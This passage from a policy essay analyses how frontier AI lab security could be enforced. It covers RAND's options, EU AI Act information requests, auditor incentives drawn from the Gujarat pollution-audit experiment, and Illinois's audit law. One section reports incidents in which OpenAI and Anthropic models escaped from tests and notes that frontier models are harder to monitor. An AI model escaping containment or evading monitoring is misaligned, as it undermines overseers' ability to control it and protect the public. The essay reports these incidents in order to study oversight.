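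Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that the parties do not. If the parties underestimate the risk, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for the harm, and a rule can correct this. Governments may well have this advantage over labs, since their intelligence services know more about foreign spies' methods. A lab could follow a rule based on secret evidence without seeing the evidence itself.

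### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American schemes that enforce security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a scheme needs

- leadership with authority, money and expertise,
- clear security requirements,
- a way to verify compliance, and
- a way to enforce it.

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps remained. The report also recommends matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and consulting the affected companies.

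They then set out four options for AI developers. The table summarises their ratings.

| Option | Main checks | Security achieved | Compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Audits, in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, government intrusion tests | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, outside audits | Medium | Medium | Medium |
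| Industry-led certification | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, outside audits | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No compulsory checks | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would need a new law and a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Developers of high-risk models would register, assess themselves and submit a security plan. The institute would then inspect them and could impose rising penalties, up to suspending a developer's operations.

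Mitch and colleagues think government-led schemes and strict standards may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, but that lighter arrangements may be enough if the risks are more modest.

The ratings are judgements based on case studies, interviews and earlier literature, not measurements of how many breaches each kind of scheme prevented. The "high" rating for compliance under government enforcement also depends on inspectors being able to find shortfalls. Legal authority raises penalties and the number of inspections, but a new institute would still have to compete with the labs for people who can recognise poor security.

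### Europe's first requests for information

The European Union's AI Act already imposes a security duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes this duty as "ensuring adequate cybersecurity of these models". The word "adequate" allows the requirement to change as new threats appear, but it also leaves room for argument about what a lab should have done.

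Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it can also demand measures to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled.

The maximum fine of $2.1 billion would make the example lab comply if its yearly chance of getting caught were above the 4.5% calculated earlier. If the lab expected a fine of only $500 million, the chance would have to be about 19%. Removing a model from the market could hurt a lab more than a fine, but it would also hurt the model's European users, so labs may doubt the Commission would do it.

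The European Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August to demand information from leading AI developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the security questions covered protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent evaluations of models, and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent separate questions about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies.

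Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had not sent the requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

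A request for information serves as a kind of inspection, but the regulator relies on the lab's own account. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must include its purpose, a deadline and a notice of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Those fines make lying risky, but they do less to prevent honest mistakes by managers who don't know what their engineers are doing.

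On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

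The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

It is not yet clear how far these powers reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's inquiries as an investigation and asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers dispute the point, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen said that information requests were the usual first step and that formal investigations were possible. By then all the companies had answered the August questions, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, was still analysing the replies.

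If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission is building secure test environments for this. Such an evaluation could reveal much more about what a model can do than about who can copy its weights. To learn who can copy them, the Commission would need something closer to the inspections and intrusion tests described above.

The regulator receives more information than the public does. Under European Commission guidelines, providers use a confidential platform to submit their safety and security frameworks, reports on individual models and reports of serious incidents. But these are all the labs' own accounts. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. Agence Europe reported in June that about 40 of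 the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That could be enough to inspect five labs a year if those 40 included people experienced in intrusion testing and had no other work.

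## Who audits the labs, and who pays the auditor

A regulator that cannot hire enough inspectors can use private auditors, who may have more time and expertise than a government office. But the regulator can't see how hard an auditor works either, so the same hidden-action problem arises with the auditor as the agent. An auditor can question engineers for weeks or accept the lab's slides after an afternoon, and both audits can end in the same two-page letter.

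Suppose thorough auditors fault four in five careless labs and never fault a careful one, while lenient auditors pass every lab. If a regulator is initially 50% confident that a lab is careful, a pass would raise that confidence to 83% if all auditors were thorough, but only to about 63% if half were lenient and the regulator didn't know which.

### The auditor's choice

In most industries the company under audit selects the auditor and pays the bill. An auditor with a careless client then has two reasons to be lenient. Thorough work costs an extra amount k, and a bad report may lose the auditor future business worth V. On the other side, the auditor loses R if somebody discovers the flaw it missed, which happens with probability m. It will be thorough and honest only if

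m × R > k + V

Suppose a thorough audit of the example lab costs an extra $1.5 million, the lab's future business is worth $3 million in profit to the auditor, and missed flaws come to light only through thefts. The careless version of the lab has a 3.2% yearly chance of a breach, so if one breach in ten comes to light, m is about 0.3% and the auditor would need to have $1.4 billion to lose. Even if every breach came to light, it would need $142 million, which is a lot for a firm that earns a few million dollars from each client. A theft also doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, since careful labs suffer breaches too.

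The labs know much better than the public which auditors are lenient, because they see how the audits are done. An auditor may therefore win more business from a reputation for leniency than from one for rigour.

The lab can also afford to pay generously for a favorable report. If an honest report would lead the regulator to enforce the $190 million security standard, that report would cost the example lab about $94 million a year. The lab could offer the auditor a small part of this sum as a bribe or, more safely, as a consulting contract.

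### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from a two-year experiment on auditing factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were presumably skipping the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant,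 the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
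- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

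The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so better incentives, and not just better auditors, explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

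The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The reforms probably also depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor, and auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

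### What a second team can measure at a lab

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy. A regulator could draw each lab's auditor from an approved list and pay the fees from a levy on all labs. This removes V from the condition above and lowers the amount the auditor must stand to lose from $1.4 billion to about $470 million, which is still far too much if only thefts expose bad audits.

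Back-checks would do more. If a second team re-examined one audit in five and had a 50% chance of finding what the auditor missed, m would be 10%. Together with random assignment, the threat of losing $15 million would then be enough to make the auditor thorough.

A second team of auditors can re-measure only part of a lab's security. Re-measuring works for factory pollution because a factory probably pollutes about as much next week as this week, and two honest engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. At a lab, the second team can similarly check who has access to the weights, which servers lack a patch, and whether the lab has kept its logs. But it can't establish whether the manager who signed last month's access review questioned any of the names. It can set off a test alert, but that only measures diligence this week, when staff may be more careful because auditors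 have just visited.

Honest teams will also disagree more often about security than about smoke. If competent teams, including the back-checkers, find a given flaw 90% of the time, a back-check will expose a miss after 9% of thorough audits and 90% of audits in which nobody looked, a tenfold difference. If the flaw is subtle and competent teams find it only half the time, a back-check will expose a miss after 25% of thorough audits and 50% of those in which nobody looked, only a twofold difference. A regulator who withheld payment on that evidence would punish many auditors for bad luck.

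There are also far fewer labs than factories. Gujarat's auditors produced thousands of readings, enough to rank the auditors by accuracy, but an auditor with one or two labs would produce too few results to base a fair bonus on. However, a regulator with five labs could back-check every audit.

Gujarat's regulator also acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants, so their owners had reason to fear an honest report. Honest audits of AI labs will change little if labs that fail them face no consequences.

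### Bounties and vigilant incentives

A government could also pay auditors according to what they catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which the government licenses private regulators and AI companies have to use one. Each regulator chooses whether to be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs it 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax regulator avoids that cost and catches nobody. The companies see whether their regulator is thorough and then decide whether to be safe.

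Under a bounty, the government pays the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. Companies that face a thorough regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses what it spent on inspections. The regulator then learns to be lax, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues prefer "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every private regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. A regulator thorough enough to deter every company from being unsafe therefore keeps its payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, and in their main example it is 1.2 units.

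The arrangement depends on the government finding out what private regulators miss. The table shows what a private regulator earns if companies behave safely only when their regulator is thorough. The last two rows cover a government that discovers only some of the misses.

| Payment scheme | Thorough regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant, government discovers every miss | 0.2 | 0 |
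| Vigilant, government discovers half | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Vigilant, government discovers one in ten | 0.2 | 1.08 |

With a payment of 1.2 units, the auditor gains from being thorough only if the government discovers more than 83% of misses. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10 units. For the example lab's auditor, whose extra cost is $1.5 million, that is $15 million. The same sum is needed with back-checks, because the withdrawn payment takes the place of R in the calculation. If only thefts exposed the misses, the payment would again have to be about $470 million.

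Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently. Private auditors would still be useful because the government would only have to check a sample of their audits. If it re-examines one audit in five well enough, the threat of re-examination can keep auditors honest in the other four.

In Bova and colleagues' model, if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a thorough regulator still misses many of them and often loses its payment, so it gives up. They see an advantage in this, because it avoids wasting money on rules that don't work or that slow useful innovation. This reasoning fits labs less well, because if a lab's breaches mostly harm outsiders, auditing would collapse where it was most needed. Bova and colleagues do find that larger payments are justified when the harm to outsiders is large.

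Vigilant payments also give an auditor a reason to hide its mistakes. If an auditor discovers months later that it overlooked an unguarded server, it would lose money by admitting the mistake. A government could weaken this incentive by letting auditors keep their payment if they correct an error before anyone else finds it.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described how audits of frontier labs might work. They want auditors to check a lab's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover sabotage and the theft of weights, research secrets and customer data.

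They insist that auditors examine the whole company, because an audit of only the public-facing service could miss exposed training systems and weight storage, just as a narrowly scoped ISO 27001 audit can.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can find | What it may miss | Rough cost |
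|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks, with access to one system and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps in the lab's policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Negligence and failures of basic security controls | Problems outside the sample, clever fraud | $1 million or more |
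| AAL-3 | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

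AAL-3 is the most relevant level for hidden effort because its auditors would review important decisions, including safety exceptions, as they happened. If a researcher asked to copy the weights to a more convenient server, the auditor could see whether the security officer refused. An auditor who is present can observe diligence that nobody could measure afterward. The audits would cost little compared with the roughly $296 million a year that society would gain if the example lab met the socially best standard. But an auditor who spends years inside a company also makes friends there, so this arrangement, which reveals the most, may also damage independence the most.

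Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, but they think this rule is too weak by itself, because an auditor may still want the company to renew its contract. They want the industry to move away from payment by the audited company, and at AAL-3 they require someone else to pay. They also suggest that no auditor should depend heavily on one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet here, because a firm that audited only five labs would get an average of 20% of its fees from each.

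### Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier labs. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It requires audits of frontier developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

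From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must be competent and that its pay can't depend on the results. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the report, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

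These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest. But the lab still hires the auditor, who will want to be hired again. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards, but auditors still invented readings. Officials in Illinois will be able to read each report and ask questions about it, which is useful but doesn't replace repeating part of the audit.

The scope of the audit is also open to argument. Morrison Foerster describes an audit of whether each lab complies with the framework it must write for itself, while Crowell & Moring describe an examination of model risks and mitigations. If the audit covers only compliance with the framework, a lab with a vaguer framework can pass more easily.

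The incident-reporting rules do little to expose a bad audit. Under both California's SB 53 and the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft soon after a clean audit could therefore go unreported if it physically harmed no one, leaving the auditor's reputation intact.

*New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026) lists penalties for developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The example lab would save far more than that by neglecting security. The state may also publish a list of compliant developers, and a lab that sells to cautious businesses might care more about being on it than about the fine. DLA Piper (2026) says it is not yet clear whether the published summaries will affect companies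 that build on the labs' models.

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit, as Cooley (2026) points out. California's two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a framework for verifying auditors but, as Mondaq noted, leave audits voluntary. The framework could help a lab that wants a credible audit find a suitable auditor, but a lab that would rather not know what an audit would find can still decline one.

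In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the arrangement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a signatory would break no law by picking a lenient auditor.

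| Scheme | Must a lab have an audit? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment (factories) | Yes | Random draw, central fund | Independent back-checkers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The lab | Two state offices receive the report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The lab, if it wants an audit | A state framework for verifying auditors |
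| White House accord | Only by voluntary promise | No binding rule | An overseer named by the President |
| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-3 | Proposal only | Somebody other than the lab pays | An oversight body that can inspect the audit |

### Scarce auditors, exposed secrets and capture

One objection to compulsory audits is that few people can do them. An auditor has to understand AI, corporate security and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and the labs are hiring the same people. If a law required audits before there were enough auditors, firms with little expertise might start selling lenient audits. Illinois may have reduced this risk by waiting. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified auditors' qualifications.

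Security is also the easiest part of the audit to staff, because penetration testing is an established trade. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. That should be enough for a handful of labs, but probably not if each lab needs a separate team for back-checks.

A second worry is that auditors will leak what they see. Auditors who know where a lab keeps its weights and which defences are weak are obvious targets for spies, especially if they visit several labs. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors work on the lab's premises or on monitored devices, and would divide the most sensitive material among different people. Another approach is to run tests inside sealed computing environments that keep each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small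 systems that were not in commercial use.

If an audit led the example lab to raise its security spending from $53 million to $190 million, society would still come out ahead as long as the auditor's presence added less than about 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a breach. That is a wide margin, but it depends on the audit changing the lab's behaviour, since otherwise there is no benefit to justify any added risk.

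Capture is harder to deal with. Auditors may come to see things as the labs do, particularly if they used to work at one, own shares in it or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the labs they audit and impose waiting periods on people who move between labs and auditors. But they accept that there are few experts, and would let recent lab employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors. This exception is sensible, but it makes the audits somewhat less independent.

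They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could set standards and withdraw accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. Even after that reform, companies still paid their own auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but the proposal did not become law.

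The oversight body's effort would be hidden too, and the labs would have a strong incentive to win its favor. It would have less work to hide, though, because it could repeat a few audits each year and compare the results. In Gujarat, academics who did not need the factories' business made the random draw. A permanent scheme for labs would have to find people who do not need the labs' business and keep them in that position for years.
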